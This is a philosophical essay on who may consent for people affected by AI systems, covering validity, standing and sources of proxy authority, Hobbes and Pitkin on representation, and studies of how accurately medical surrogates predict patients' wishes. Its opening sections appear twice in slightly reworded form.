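# Who May Consent on Behalf of People Affected by AI Systems

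## What does it take for one person's consent to count for another?

Proxy consent is agreement that one person or body gives, or claims to give, on behalf of someone else. Parents sign school forms, guardians approve operations, unions agree to their members' terms of work, and executors license the books of dead novelists. Doctors, lawyers and political theorists have long argued about these arrangements, mostly without reading each other's work.

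Developers train AI systems on text, pictures and recordings that millions of people made, and a program can convincingly imitate someone's voice from a short sample. Employers, hospitals and police forces use AI systems to monitor people and to help decide what happens to them. Often nobody can ask the people affected for consent, because they are dead, very young, too ill, too numerous, or unaware that there is anything to ask about. Somebody else then offers to answer for them. In the broad sense, a proxy is any person or body that claims to consent or refuse for someone else, who is called the represented person.

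### What consent does, and when it works

A surgeon who operates on a competent patient commits assault unless the patient has validly consented. In *Autonomy*, the philosophers DeGrazia and Millum (2021) explain consent as a waiver, in which the patient gives up his right not to be cut, but only towards this surgeon and for these cuts. The validity of his consent doesn't depend on whether he chose well. People can validly agree to things they will regret, and a doctor who lies to get a patient's agreement has no valid consent even if the treatment is the best thing for the patient.

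Consent of this kind requires capacity, which is the ability to reason about a decision in light of one's own values. Many bioethicists hold that a person may have capacity for one decision and lack it for another, since choosing clothes requires less of it than planning a retirement. The Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health tailors its capacity assessments to the study a volunteer would join. Someone may therefore need a proxy for decisions about her investments but not for decisions about her photographs.

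Philosophers disagree more about what information consent requires. DeGrazia and Millum imagine Diego, who lets a friend twist his sore neck and can't turn his head the next day. They consider his consent valid because the friend knew no more about necks than he did. If an osteopath had done the same twist, knowing it was dangerous and keeping quiet, Diego's consent would have been invalid, even though he would have understood just as much. They conclude that the duty to disclose is meant to stop one party from controlling the other's choice. Beyond that, they think a person need only understand that he is consenting, how he signals it, and what he is permitting.

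Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, requires more than DeGrazia and Millum do. If a patient agrees to have his prostate removed because the physician failed to mention that this causes sterility, the consent fails because the physician did not put him in a good enough position to decide. Dougherty adds that ignorance of an act's purpose or risks can sometimes invalidate consent even when the other party has given all the help it could. Someone who ticks a box under a full, plain account of model training, but pictures something much vaguer, has probably consented by DeGrazia and Millum's test but perhaps not by Dougherty's.

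Most consent boxes do not come with a full, plain account of what the user is accepting. Websites usually follow what privacy lawyers call notice and choice, in which the company states what it collects and asks the user to accept. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, objects that users cannot work out how companies will combine and share their information, and that they accept because the terms are complex and non-negotiable.

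That second complaint concerns voluntariness. Threats invalidate consent and offers usually don't, but telling them apart requires a baseline. DeGrazia and Millum use a moral one: a proposal is a threat if carrying it out would leave the person worse off than she *should* be. A public pharmacist who withholds medicine until the patient pays a bribe is making a threat, even though the patient is no worse off than before he walked in. Likewise, an employer who says "license us your voice or lose your job" coerces the worker only if the employer had no right to attach that condition to the job, which the two sides would dispute.

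Valid consent also has a scope, meaning the matters and uses it covers. DeGrazia and Millum describe a researcher who collected blood samples from diabetes patients for diabetes research and, ten years later, wants to search the samples for genes linked to heart disease and mood disorders. If the consent form restricted the research to diabetes, the patients have not agreed to the new study. If she can easily reach them, she should ask again. Otherwise, she may go ahead only if the value of the research outweighs the wrong of proceeding without consent, and she should then interfere with their rights as little as possible. AI developers who hold old archives of speech or medical records are in the same position.

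Finally, people can take consent back. Research participants may withdraw at any point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats a substantial intervention on an unwilling patient as impermissible even if she agreed to it repeatedly before changing her mind. However, withdrawing consent to AI training, like withdrawing consent to surgery, doesn't undo what has already been done. A woman who lent her recordings to a speech company can stop it from making more and ask it to delete its files, but any model it has already trained on them still reflects them until the company retrains it.

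Silence can count as consent when everyone knows the convention, as when the chair of a meeting asks for objections and hears none. People who defend opt-out schemes, such as those for organ donation, often speak of "presumed consent", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. It may mean that the person has presumably agreed, which is doubtful if all she did was fail to opt out. It may also mean that she would have agreed if asked, which may well be true but is a prediction rather than an act of consent. DeGrazia and Millum make the same point about substituted judgment, the standard under which proxies decide as they think the represented person would have decided. Even a very accurate judgment of this sort does not exercise the person's right, and its value is as evidence of her interests.

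### Standing to consent

A person who is competent, well informed and under no pressure may still be unable to consent to a neighbour's operation, because they lack standing, the authority that makes someone's yes or no count. Dougherty uses the phrase "personal domain" for the area over which someone has authority, including their person and property. A person's standing to consent for herself covers only that domain. In Singh's example, an AI agent, a program that acts for its user, needs consent to post a picture of Alice with her friends. Alice can consent only for herself, so the agent needs her friends' consent too.

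Standing to consent is different from legal standing, the right to bring a lawsuit. US federal courts ask whether the plaintiff suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. A widow may be able to sue over the operation that killed her husband, though she had no power to consent to it while he could decide for himself. Someone whose photographs a company copied without asking may be unable to prove an injury, but may still be the only person who could have consented to the copying.

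The power to consent is different from moral status, which a being has if it matters for its own sake. A newborn has moral status but cannot consent to anything. A limited company can sign contracts, yet few people think that winding it up would wrong the company itself.

### Where a proxy's authority comes from

A proxy's consent must meet the same conditions as anyone else's, so a developer who deceives a guardian does not get valid consent from her. The proxy also needs authority over decisions that belong to someone else, and there are five common ways to acquire it.

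A person may appoint a proxy to consent for them. For example, before an operation, a woman may sign a form naming her sister to decide for her if she cannot. This is the most secure source of a proxy's authority, because the sister's authority comes from the woman herself. On what philosophers call the extension view, the sister's decisions carry the woman's autonomy into the future. In *Consent for others*, the bioethicist Wrigley poses a dilemma for this view. If the sister's decisions have the full authority that the woman's own would have, the sister could appoint another proxy, who could appoint another, until somebody the woman never chose is deciding for her. If they have less, nobody needs to treat them as though the woman had made them. One reply is that the form can forbid the sister to appoint another proxy. This avoids the problem, but it means that the woman gave her sister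 limited authority to decide, not her autonomy itself, which is probably the right way to think of it anyway.

Where a patient has not appointed anyone to consent for them, a close relationship may be enough if the law gives relatives that power. When a man collapses and cannot decide for himself, Maryland law ranks the people who may decide for him (spouse, adult child, parent, sibling, other relative), and clinicians turn to the highest-ranked person available. In the United Kingdom, health professionals decide unless the patient or a court has named someone, so his wife could only give her opinion. Wrigley thinks relatives can offer only advice in their own right, not consent, even though they often know the patient's values best.

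A court may appoint a proxy. For example, a judge might make a niece the guardian of an uncle who has advanced dementia and never named anyone. Her authority comes from the court, which can limit or end it. Judges are also cautious about what they authorise themselves. Wrigley gives the example of sterilising a person who cannot consent. Even if this seemed to be in the person's interests, a court would be unlikely to allow it without a pressing need to protect their health.

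A group may choose someone to speak for its members. For example, factory workers elect a union committee, and the committee accepts a new shift pattern that also applies to workers who voted for other candidates. The tie between the individual and the proxy is looser here than in the sister's case, because each member can vote on who the proxy will be but can't decide it alone.

Inheritance or ownership differs from the other grounds because the owner is, strictly speaking, consenting on her own behalf. A daughter who inherits her father's letters and their copyright can let a publisher print them without knowing or caring what he would have wanted, because she is agreeing to the use of something that used to be his and is now hers. This causes only occasional scandal with letters, but it is much stranger when the heir inherits a right to use a face or a voice.

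### Agreeing, refusing, advising and objecting

A proxy may have only some of the powers to agree, refuse, advise and object. A proxy who *agrees* waives the represented person's right, so the other party may go ahead. One who *refuses* keeps the right in force, so the other party must stop. One who *advises* reports what the person wanted, or what would be good for them, and leaves the decision to someone else. One who *objects* contests a decision that someone else is making. The objection doesn't settle the matter, but the decision-maker must answer it. The wife can agree and refuse in Baltimore, whereas in Birmingham she can advise and object.

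It often takes less authority to refuse than to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that a patient's "no" to an intervention in the body often counts even when the patient lacks the capacity or information for a valid "yes". This point is about a person's own refusal and extends only partly to proxies. If a cousin of doubtful authority refuses a licence to use a sick singer's voice, the company loses some time and can find someone better placed to decide. If the same cousin refuses a blood transfusion, the singer may die. Accepting a refusal from someone with doubtful authority is tolerable where little happens if nobody acts, which is true of most uses of data but few emergencies.

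### Using what is someone's, and acting on someone

AI affects people in two ways that call for different permissions. It may use something of theirs, as when a developer trains a model on their messages or copies their face, or it may act on them, as when software monitors their work, ranks their job application or drives a car past them.

When an AI system uses something that belongs to a person, such as recordings of their voice, the parties can often specify in writing which recordings may be used, for which product and until what date. Ownership and inheritance can affect who may consent to such uses. Consenting to an employer's monitoring of another adult requires authority over that person's affairs, which can come from appointment, a court, a group or sometimes kinship, but cannot be inherited. A company may train a model on its call-centre workers' conversations and then use the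 model to score their calls. A proxy who can consent to the scoring on the workers' behalf may have no authority over the use of their voices.

A prior question is whether a given effect needs consent at all. Singh holds that, ideally, any party that an action adversely affects, or might, must consent to it. DeGrazia and Millum's test is narrower. They hold that consent waives a right, so it is needed only where there is a right to waive. They think, for example, that people generally have no right to stop a researcher from noting how they behave in public. They also point out that most of us accept imposing small risks on others without their consent, since otherwise nobody could drive. The narrower test looks more workable, since a shopkeeper who loses customers to a rival's AI system suffers a real loss but has no veto over the system's use. But the test depends on what rights people have,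 and even if they have no right against one researcher taking notes, it is far from obvious that they have none against a network of cameras that recognises faces.

### Hobbes and Pitkin on representation

Thomas Hobbes came close to saying that a commission is enough to make a proxy a genuine representative in "Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated", chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651). He borrowed his terms from the stage. The representative is an "actor", the represented person is the "author" who owns the actor's words, and authority is the right to do an act, which the actor gets from whoever holds that right. When the actor makes an agreement, it binds the author as if the author had made it, as far as the commission goes "but no further".

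Hobbes held that anyone who makes an agreement with a representative without knowing his authority "doth it at his own peril". If the authority turns out to be feigned, the agreement binds only the person who claimed it. Children and people without the use of reason can have a representative but cannot authorize one, so a guardian's authority has to come from whoever has the right to govern them. A crowd becomes one person through a common representative only if every member consents, a condition the factory's union committee would not meet.

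The political theorist Hanna Pitkin called this definition incomplete and one-sided in *Hobbes's Concept of Representation—II* (1964). Authorisation determines who holds the position but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* notes, it supplies no standard for judging how well the holder behaves. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Pitkin argued that a representative must also act in the interest of the represented and "must be responsive to him rather than the other way around" (quoted in Fossen 2019, *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*).

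Representatives can be responsive to their constituents without always obeying them. Political theorists have long divided representatives into delegates, who follow their constituents' expressed wishes, and trustees, who follow their own judgment. Pitkin refused to choose between the two. Fossen reads her demand for responsiveness as requiring representatives to be able to justify their actions by the interests of the people they represent, and to leave those interests open to dispute. Someone who claims to put constituents first but ignores their criticism is not representing them.

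Critics reply that representatives help shape what people want, so people's wishes cannot be an independent test of representatives. I think Fossen's reading withstands this objection because it concerns how a representative handles disagreement and does not require anyone's wishes to be fixed beforehand.

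## What does it take for one person's consent to count for another?

Proxy consent is agreement that one person or body gives, or claims to give, on behalf of someone else. Parents sign school forms, guardians approve operations, unions agree to their members' terms of work, and executors license the books of dead novelists. Doctors, lawyers and political theorists have long argued about these arrangements, mostly without reading each other's work.

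Developers train AI systems on text, pictures and recordings that millions of people made, and a program can use a short sample of someone's voice to produce speech that passes for their own. Employers, hospitals and police forces use AI systems to monitor people and to help decide what happens to them. Often nobody can ask the people concerned, because they are dead, very young, too ill, too many, or unaware that there is anything to ask about. Someone else then offers to answer for them. In the broad sense, a proxy is any person or body that claims to consent or refuse for someone else, who is called the represented person.

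### What consent does, and when it works

A surgeon who operates on a competent patient without his permission assaults him, but the same incision is ordinary surgery if the patient has validly consented. In *Autonomy*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) explain the difference as a waiver, in which the patient gives up his right not to be cut, but only for this surgeon and these cuts. Whether consent is valid is separate from whether the choice is a good one. People can validly agree to things they will regret, and a doctor who lies to get a patient's agreement has no valid consent even if the treatment is the best thing for the patient.

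This kind of consent requires capacity, the ability to reason about a decision in light of one's own values. Many bioethicists hold that a person may have capacity for one decision and lack it for another, since choosing clothes takes less reasoning than planning a retirement. The Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health tailors its capacity assessments to the study a volunteer would join. So someone who needs a proxy to manage her investments may still be able to make her own decisions about her photographs.

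Philosophers disagree more about information. DeGrazia and Millum imagine Diego, who lets a friend twist his sore neck. The friend knows no more about necks than Diego does, and Diego's consent is valid even though he can't turn his head the next day. If an osteopath knows that the same twist is dangerous and doesn't tell Diego, the consent is not valid, although Diego understands as much as he did with his friend. They conclude that the duty to disclose exists to stop one party from controlling the other's choice. Apart from disclosure, the person consenting only needs to understand that he is consenting, how he signals it, and what he is permitting.

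In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, Dougherty requires more for valid consent than DeGrazia and Millum do. If a patient agrees to have his prostate removed because the physician failed to mention that this causes sterility, the consent is invalid because the physician did not put him in a good enough position to decide. Dougherty adds that ignorance of an act's purpose or risks can sometimes invalidate consent even when the other party has done all it could to help the person understand. Someone who ticks a box under a full, plain account of model training, but has a much vaguer idea of what it involves, has probably consented by DeGrazia and Millum's test but perhaps not by Dougherty's.

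Most consent boxes do not come with a full, plain account of what the user is agreeing to. Websites usually follow what privacy scholars call notice and choice, in which the company states what it collects and asks the user to accept. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, objects that users cannot work out how companies will combine and share their information, and that they accept because the terms are complex and non-negotiable.

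Take-it-or-leave-it terms raise the question of whether consent is voluntary. Threats invalidate consent and offers usually don't, but telling them apart requires a baseline. DeGrazia and Millum use a moral baseline, on which a proposal is a threat if carrying it out would leave the person worse off than she *should* be. A public pharmacist who withholds medicine until the patient pays a bribe is making a threat, even though the patient is no worse off than before he walked in. By the same reasoning, an employer who says "license us your voice or lose your job" coerces the worker only if the employer had no right to attach that condition to the job, which the two sides would dispute.

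Valid consent also has a scope, the matters and uses it covers. DeGrazia and Millum describe a researcher who collected blood samples from diabetes patients for diabetes research and, ten years later, wants to search them for genes linked to heart disease and mood disorders. If the consent form limited the research to diabetes, the patients have not agreed to the new study. She should ask them again if she can easily reach them. Otherwise, she may go ahead only if the value of the research outweighs the wrong of proceeding without consent, and she should interfere with their rights as little as possible. AI developers with old archives of speech or medical records are in the same position.

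People can also withdraw consent. Research participants may do so at any point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats a substantial intervention on an unwilling patient as impermissible even if she agreed to it repeatedly before changing her mind. But withdrawal doesn't undo what has already been done. A woman who lent her recordings to a speech company can stop it from making more and ask it to delete its files, but a model already trained on the recordings still carries their influence until the company retrains it.

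Silence can count as consent when everyone knows the convention, as when the chair of a meeting asks for objections and hears none. Defenders of opt-out schemes, such as those for organ donation, often speak of "presumed consent", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. It may mean that the person has presumably agreed, which is doubtful if she merely failed to opt out. Or it may mean that she would have agreed if asked, which may well be true but is only a prediction. DeGrazia and Millum make a similar point about substituted judgment, the standard under which proxies decide as they think the represented person would have decided. Even a very accurate substituted judgment does not exercise the person's right. It is valuable as evidence of her interests, which proxies consider directly under the rival best-interests standard.

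### Standing to consent

A competent, well-informed neighbour under no pressure still cannot consent to an operation on the man next door, because the neighbour lacks standing, the authority that makes someone's yes or no count. Dougherty uses the phrase "personal domain" for the area over which someone has authority, including their person and property. A person's standing to consent for herself covers that domain and nothing beyond it. Singh gives the example of an AI agent, a program that acts for its user, posting a picture of Alice with her friends. Alice can consent for herself, but the agent also needs her friends' consent because they are in the picture too.

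Standing to consent is different from legal standing, the right to bring a lawsuit. In US federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could repair. A widow may be able to sue over the operation that killed her husband, though she had no power to consent to it while he could decide for himself. Conversely, someone whose photographs a company copied without asking may be the only person who could have consented, yet be unable to prove an injury.

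The ability to consent is different from moral status, which a being has if it matters for its own sake. A newborn has moral status but cannot consent to anything. A limited company can sign contracts, though few people think that dissolving it would wrong the company itself.

### Where a proxy's authority comes from

A proxy's consent has to meet the same conditions as anyone else's, so if a developer deceives a guardian, her consent is not valid. The proxy also needs the authority to make a decision that would normally belong to someone else, and there are five common ways to acquire it.

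A person may appoint their own proxy. Before an operation, for example, a woman signs a form naming her sister to decide for her if she cannot. This is the most secure source of a proxy's authority, because the sister's authority comes from the woman's own. On what philosophers call the extension view, the sister's decisions extend the woman's autonomy into the future. Wrigley's *Consent for others* raises a dilemma for that view. If the sister's decisions have the full authority that the woman's own would have, the sister could appoint another proxy, who could appoint another, until someone the woman never chose is deciding for her. If they have less, nobody has to treat them as the woman's own. One reply is that the form can forbid the sister to pass the job on. That works, but it means accepting that the woman gave her sister limited authority rather than her own autonomy, which is probably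 the right way to think of it.

When no one has been appointed to consent for a patient, a close relative may be able to do so. Maryland law ranks the candidates (spouse, adult child, parent, sibling, other relative), and clinicians turn to the highest-ranked one available. In the United Kingdom, health professionals decide unless the patient or a court has named somebody. If a man collapses, his wife could therefore have statutory power to consent for him in Maryland but could only give her opinion in the UK. Wrigley thinks that relatives, though they often know the patient's values best, have no power of their own to consent and can only advise.

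A court may appoint a proxy, as when a judge makes a niece the guardian of an uncle with advanced dementia who never named a proxy himself. Her authority comes from the court, which can limit or end it. Judges are also cautious about what they will authorise themselves. Wrigley gives the example of the forced sterilisation of a person who cannot consent, which a court would be unlikely to allow without a pressing need to protect that person's health, even if it seemed to be in their interests.

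A group may choose someone to speak for its members. For example, factory workers elect a union committee, and the committee accepts a new shift pattern that also applies to the workers who voted for other candidates. The connection between the individual and the proxy is weaker than in the sister's case, because a member can vote for a proxy but can't choose one alone.

Inheritance or ownership differs from the other grounds because the person consenting is, strictly speaking, doing so on their own behalf. A daughter who inherits her father's letters and their copyright can let a publisher print them without knowing or caring what he would have wanted, because they now belong to her. With letters, this only occasionally causes a scandal, but it is much stranger when she inherits a right to use his face or voice.

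### Agreeing, refusing, advising and objecting

A person can have some authority to act for another without having all of it. A proxy who *agrees* waives the represented person's right, so the other party may go ahead. A proxy who *refuses* keeps the right in force, and the other party must stop. To *advise* is to report what the person wanted, or what would be good for them, and leave the decision to someone else. To *object* is to contest someone else's decision while it is being made; an objection doesn't settle the matter, but whoever is deciding must respond to it. The wife can agree and refuse in Baltimore, whereas in Birmingham she can advise and object.

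Refusing often takes less authority than agreeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consent observes that a patient's refusal of a bodily intervention often counts even when the patient lacks the capacity or information to give valid consent. This applies only partly to refusals by proxies. If a cousin of doubtful authority refuses to license a sick singer's voice, the company loses some time and can find somebody better placed to decide. If the same cousin refuses a blood transfusion for the singer, the singer may die. A refusal by someone with doubtful authority is therefore tolerable where inaction does little harm, which is true of most uses of data but few emergencies.

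### Using what is someone's, and acting on someone

AI affects people in two ways that call for different permissions. It may use something of theirs, for example, when a developer trains a model on their messages or copies their face. Or it may act on them, such as when software monitors their work, ranks their job application or drives a car past them in the street.

When an AI system uses something of a person's, such as their recorded voice, the parties can often specify in writing what may be used, for which product and until when. Ownership and inheritance can help determine who may consent, because there is something to own. But nobody inherits the power to let an employer monitor another adult. To consent to that monitoring, a proxy needs authority over the person's affairs, which can come from appointment, a court, a group or sometimes kinship. A company might train a model on its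 call-centre workers' conversations and then use it to score their calls. A proxy who can consent to the scoring on their behalf may have no authority over the use of their voices for training.

Whether one person can consent for another matters only if the effect in question needs consent at all. Singh holds that, ideally, every party whom an action adversely affects, or might, must consent to it. DeGrazia and Millum argue more narrowly that consent waives a right, so it is needed only where there is a right to waive. They think, for example, that people generally have no right against a researcher's noting how they behave in public. They also point out that most people accept imposing small risks on others without their agreement. The narrower test looks more workable, since it gives no veto to a shopkeeper who loses customers to a rival's AI system. But it moves the argument to what rights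 people have, and it is far from obvious that a rule suited to one researcher with a notebook also suits a network of cameras that recognises faces.

### Hobbes and Pitkin on representation

In 1651, Thomas Hobbes came close to saying that a commission is enough to make a proxy a genuine representative. In "Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated", chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, he borrowed his terms from the stage. The representative is an "actor", the represented person is the "author" who owns the actor's words, and authority is the right to do an act, which the actor gets from whoever holds that right. An agreement the actor makes binds the author as if the author had made it, as far as the commission goes "but no further".

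Hobbes held that anyone who makes an agreement with a representative without knowing his authority "doth it at his own peril". If the representative only pretended to have authority, the agreement binds him alone. In his account, children and people without the use of reason can have representatives but cannot authorize them, so a guardian's authority has to come from whoever has the right to govern them. A crowd becomes one person through a common representative only if every member consents, and the factory's union committee would not meet that condition.

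The political theorist Hanna Pitkin (1964), in *Hobbes's Concept of Representation—II*, called Hobbes's definition of representation as authorisation incomplete and one-sided. Authorisation settles who holds the position but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* notes, provides no standard for judging how well the holder behaves. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Pitkin argued that a representative must also act in the interest of the represented and "must be responsive to him rather than the other way around" (quoted in Fossen, 2019, *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*).

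Responsive representatives need not always obey their constituents. Political theorists have long divided representatives into delegates, who follow their constituents' expressed wishes, and trustees, who follow their own judgment. Pitkin refused to choose between the two. Fossen reads her demand for responsiveness as requiring representatives to be able to justify what they do in terms of the interests of the represented, and to leave those interests open to dispute. Someone who claims to put constituents first but ignores their criticism is not representing them.

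Critics reply that representatives help to shape what people want, so people's wishes cannot be an independent test of their representatives. This objection does not defeat Fossen's reading, which concerns how a representative handles disagreement and does not require anyone's wishes to be fixed beforehand. A harder problem is that Pitkin never adequately explained how to identify people's interests. Her demand for responsiveness is also least useful when the represented person cannot respond, as with an infant or someone who does not know that a company holds her data. The only guide is then the proxy's own interpretation of her interests.

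Andrew Rehfeld, another political theorist, avoids these difficulties by counting as a representative anyone the relevant audience accepts as one. That may adequately describe how people come to be seen as spokesmen, but it would not work as a rule for consent, because the audience is often the company seeking that consent.

Hobbes and Pitkin can disagree about the same proxy. Suppose a retired broadcaster signs a document giving her nephew authority over all uses of her recorded voice. He licenses it to a firm that builds a digital replica, a synthetic voice realistic enough to pass for hers, and the firm sells it to a betting company for advertisements. She tells him she hates the advertisements, and he stops answering her calls. On Hobbes's account, the licence binds her because it falls within the authority she gave him, and the firm met its obligation by checking the document. On Pitkin's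 account, the nephew is no longer representing her, even though he has written authority.

Now suppose she signed nothing. She is in hospital, and her husband tells the firm that she would never agree, asks her about it on her better days, and passes on what she says. Hobbes would say that she has not authorized him, but by Pitkin's standard he is doing what a representative does. He still cannot license her voice, because representing her faithfully does not give him the power to waive her rights. But he can advise and object, and a firm that hears from him has good reason to wait until it can ask her.

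## Who speaks for an adult who cannot decide, and how well?

Between a quarter and a third of hospitalised adults lack the capacity to decide when an important decision is due, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026). Doctors use the term "surrogate" for a proxy who makes medical decisions for such a patient. Researchers have compared surrogates' answers with patients' own for more than thirty years, so there is unusually good evidence on how well surrogates speak for patients.

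### The order medicine follows

Clinicians look first for an advance directive, a document in which a competent person sets out which treatments she would accept or refuse if she later lost capacity. Most people never write one. Those who do often leave instructions that are too general to apply. A doctor can't tell from "no heroic measures", for example, whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia. Even clear wishes may not be recorded correctly. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a multi-hospital study in which patients' stated wishes matched the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time.

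An agent whom the patient appointed while competent comes next, such as a sister named on a form before an operation. The agent's power starts when clinicians find that the patient has lost capacity. If the patient also left instructions, the agent's job is mostly to apply them to events the patient didn't foresee.

If the patient named nobody, most US states direct clinicians to a ranking of relatives like Maryland's, according to Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* Quebec also lets relatives consent to care without a court ruling, but requires a court-appointed representative for non-emergency research, according to Bravo, Arcand and colleagues (2012) in *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*. A ranking works at night, when no judge is available, but it is crude.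 A husband who moved out years ago but never divorced can outrank the sister who visits every day.

If a person has no relatives, the relatives disagree, or the decisions go well beyond one operation, someone can ask a court to appoint a guardian. The judge hears evidence about the person's capacity and may give the guardian power over medical care, housing, money or all of these. Going to court is the last resort, but in Maryland and many other states an existing guardian takes priority over the spouse. Guardians have the clearest legal authority of any surrogate but sometimes know the person least, because some are professionals who first met the person after the decline. A full guardianship can also take away the person's legal power to sign a lease or refuse a care home, which an advance directive never does.

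### Substituted judgment and best interests

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's *Deciding for Others* (1989), a standard work on surrogates, separates the question of who should decide from how that person should decide. Its order of standards for how to decide is still the usual one. The surrogate follows an applicable advance directive if there is one, uses substituted judgment if there isn't, and decides by the patient's best interests when nobody knows enough about the patient's values or the patient never had capacity.

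*Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that substituted judgment combines a prediction of what the patient would choose with a moral claim that the surrogate ought to make the same choice. Under the best interests standard, the surrogate weighs pain, function, length of life and whatever else a reasonable person would care about. The two standards can lead to opposite decisions. If a Jehovah's Witness who has refused transfusions all his life is bleeding heavily, substituted judgment rules out a transfusion, while best interests, at least as most doctors would apply it, recommends one.

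A directive ranks above a substituted judgment, which is a guess about what the patient would say, partly because it is more reliable evidence, as Funer and Hempeler point out. Buchanan and Brock, whom they quote, insist that directives are also "*performative*, not merely evidentiary". Signing one is an act, like signing a will. A directive is therefore still the patient's decision even if it astonishes everyone who knew her, whereas a substituted judgment that did so would probably be a mistake. Buchanan and Brock did concede that a directive has less force than a choice made on the spot, because treatments improve, a person's interests can change in ways she never imagined, and nobody is there when she signs to try to talk her out of it.

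In practice, surrogates mix the standards. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study, mainly of educated white American women, in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Quebec's Civil Code also mixes them, requiring the proxy to act "in the sole interest of that person" while taking her wishes into account as far as possible.

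### Dworkin and Dresser on dementia

The usual order puts earlier instructions above present welfare, and this is hardest to accept in dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. She read her mystery novel at random places, painted the same simple picture over and over, and loved peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches. Dworkin supposes that, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had Alzheimer's, and that she now has a pneumonia that antibiotics would cure. He asks what we should do.

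He concludes that her doctors should withhold the antibiotics. People have experiential interests, in comfort and enjoyment, and critical interests, in their life going well by their own standards. On his account, respect for autonomy protects the ability to shape a life around one's own values. Margo has lost that ability and can't form a new view about how her life should go, so the last view she formed still governs. He thinks that overriding it out of kindness would wrong the whole person, whose life includes its final years.

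Rebecca Dresser, a lawyer and bioethicist, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that people who sign advance directives usually know little about what dementia is like for those who have it, and that no one has to check that they understand, as a surgeon must before an operation. She added that many people take life as it comes and have no strong view of how it should end. She also argued that following the directive would end the life of the patient as she is now, who has pleasures of her own and whom the state has good reason to protect.

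Much of the disagreement is about whether someone can still have a stake in something she can no longer understand. Dworkin seems right that she can, since most of us think it possible to wrong a person by breaking a promise she has forgotten. But Dresser's point about ignorance weakens many actual directives. A refusal by a woman who nursed her own mother through Alzheimer's deserves much more weight than a box ticked in a lawyer's office. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska added in 1999 that many people in the middle stages of the disease still *value* things, not merely enjoy them, so Dworkin's argument applies to fewer patients than he supposed.

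### How often surrogates are right

A patient in a coma cannot confirm a surrogate's answer, so researchers question pairs of people while both are well. The patient says what she would want in an imagined illness, and the surrogate separately guesses her answer. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient unconscious on a ventilator for months with little hope of waking, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops. Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs and 19,526 paired responses, and found that surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68% of the time.

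Tossing a coin would give the right answer to half of such yes-or-no questions. Someone who knew the patient's answer to 36% of them and tossed a coin for the rest would score 68%, which gives a rough sense of how much surrogates know. Bravo and colleagues report that accuracy in the same review was 79% for questions about the patient's current health and 58% for questions about dementia. By the same arithmetic, surrogates know about one answer in six on dementia questions and guess the rest.

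Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, call surrogates "no more reliable than chance". Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, wrote that surrogates' accuracy "seems to hover around chance". If chance means 50%, the review contradicts both claims, because its 95% confidence interval for surrogates' accuracy runs from 63% to 72%. Prince and colleagues also report that surrogates err in one-third to one-half of cases, and only an error rate of one-half would match chance.

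But 50% is the right benchmark only where patients split evenly. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues, 2013) presented four hypothetical strokes to 200 emergency-department patients and the companions they chose as surrogates. Nearly all the patients wanted a clot-dissolving drug over no treatment, and nearly all the surrogates predicted that they would. At those rates, patients and surrogates paired at random would agree 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The chance column below is calculated from the study's counts.

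| Choice put to the pair | Observed agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 95% | 0.18 |
| Drug or clot-removal procedure | 87% | 86% | 0.07 |
| Drug or ordinary randomised trial | 74% | 71% | 0.11 |
| Drug or trial that shifts patients towards the better treatment | 49% | 50% | −0.02 |

Bryant and colleagues warn that kappa is unfairly low when almost everyone gives the same answer, and they prefer another statistic, which shows fairly good to excellent agreement for every choice except the last. Their caution is reasonable, since a surrogate who correctly predicts that a patient would want the drug is still right, even if the prediction took little inside knowledge. But the study still shows that a high percentage of agreement can be weak evidence of how well surrogates know patients' wishes.

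Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a rule that used no information about the individual patient. The rule predicted that every patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would not want it otherwise. In the scenarios they could test, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%, though the researchers suspect these scenarios were easier than average. On the available evidence, surrogates predict patients' wishes better than chance, but no better than someone who knows only what most Americans want.

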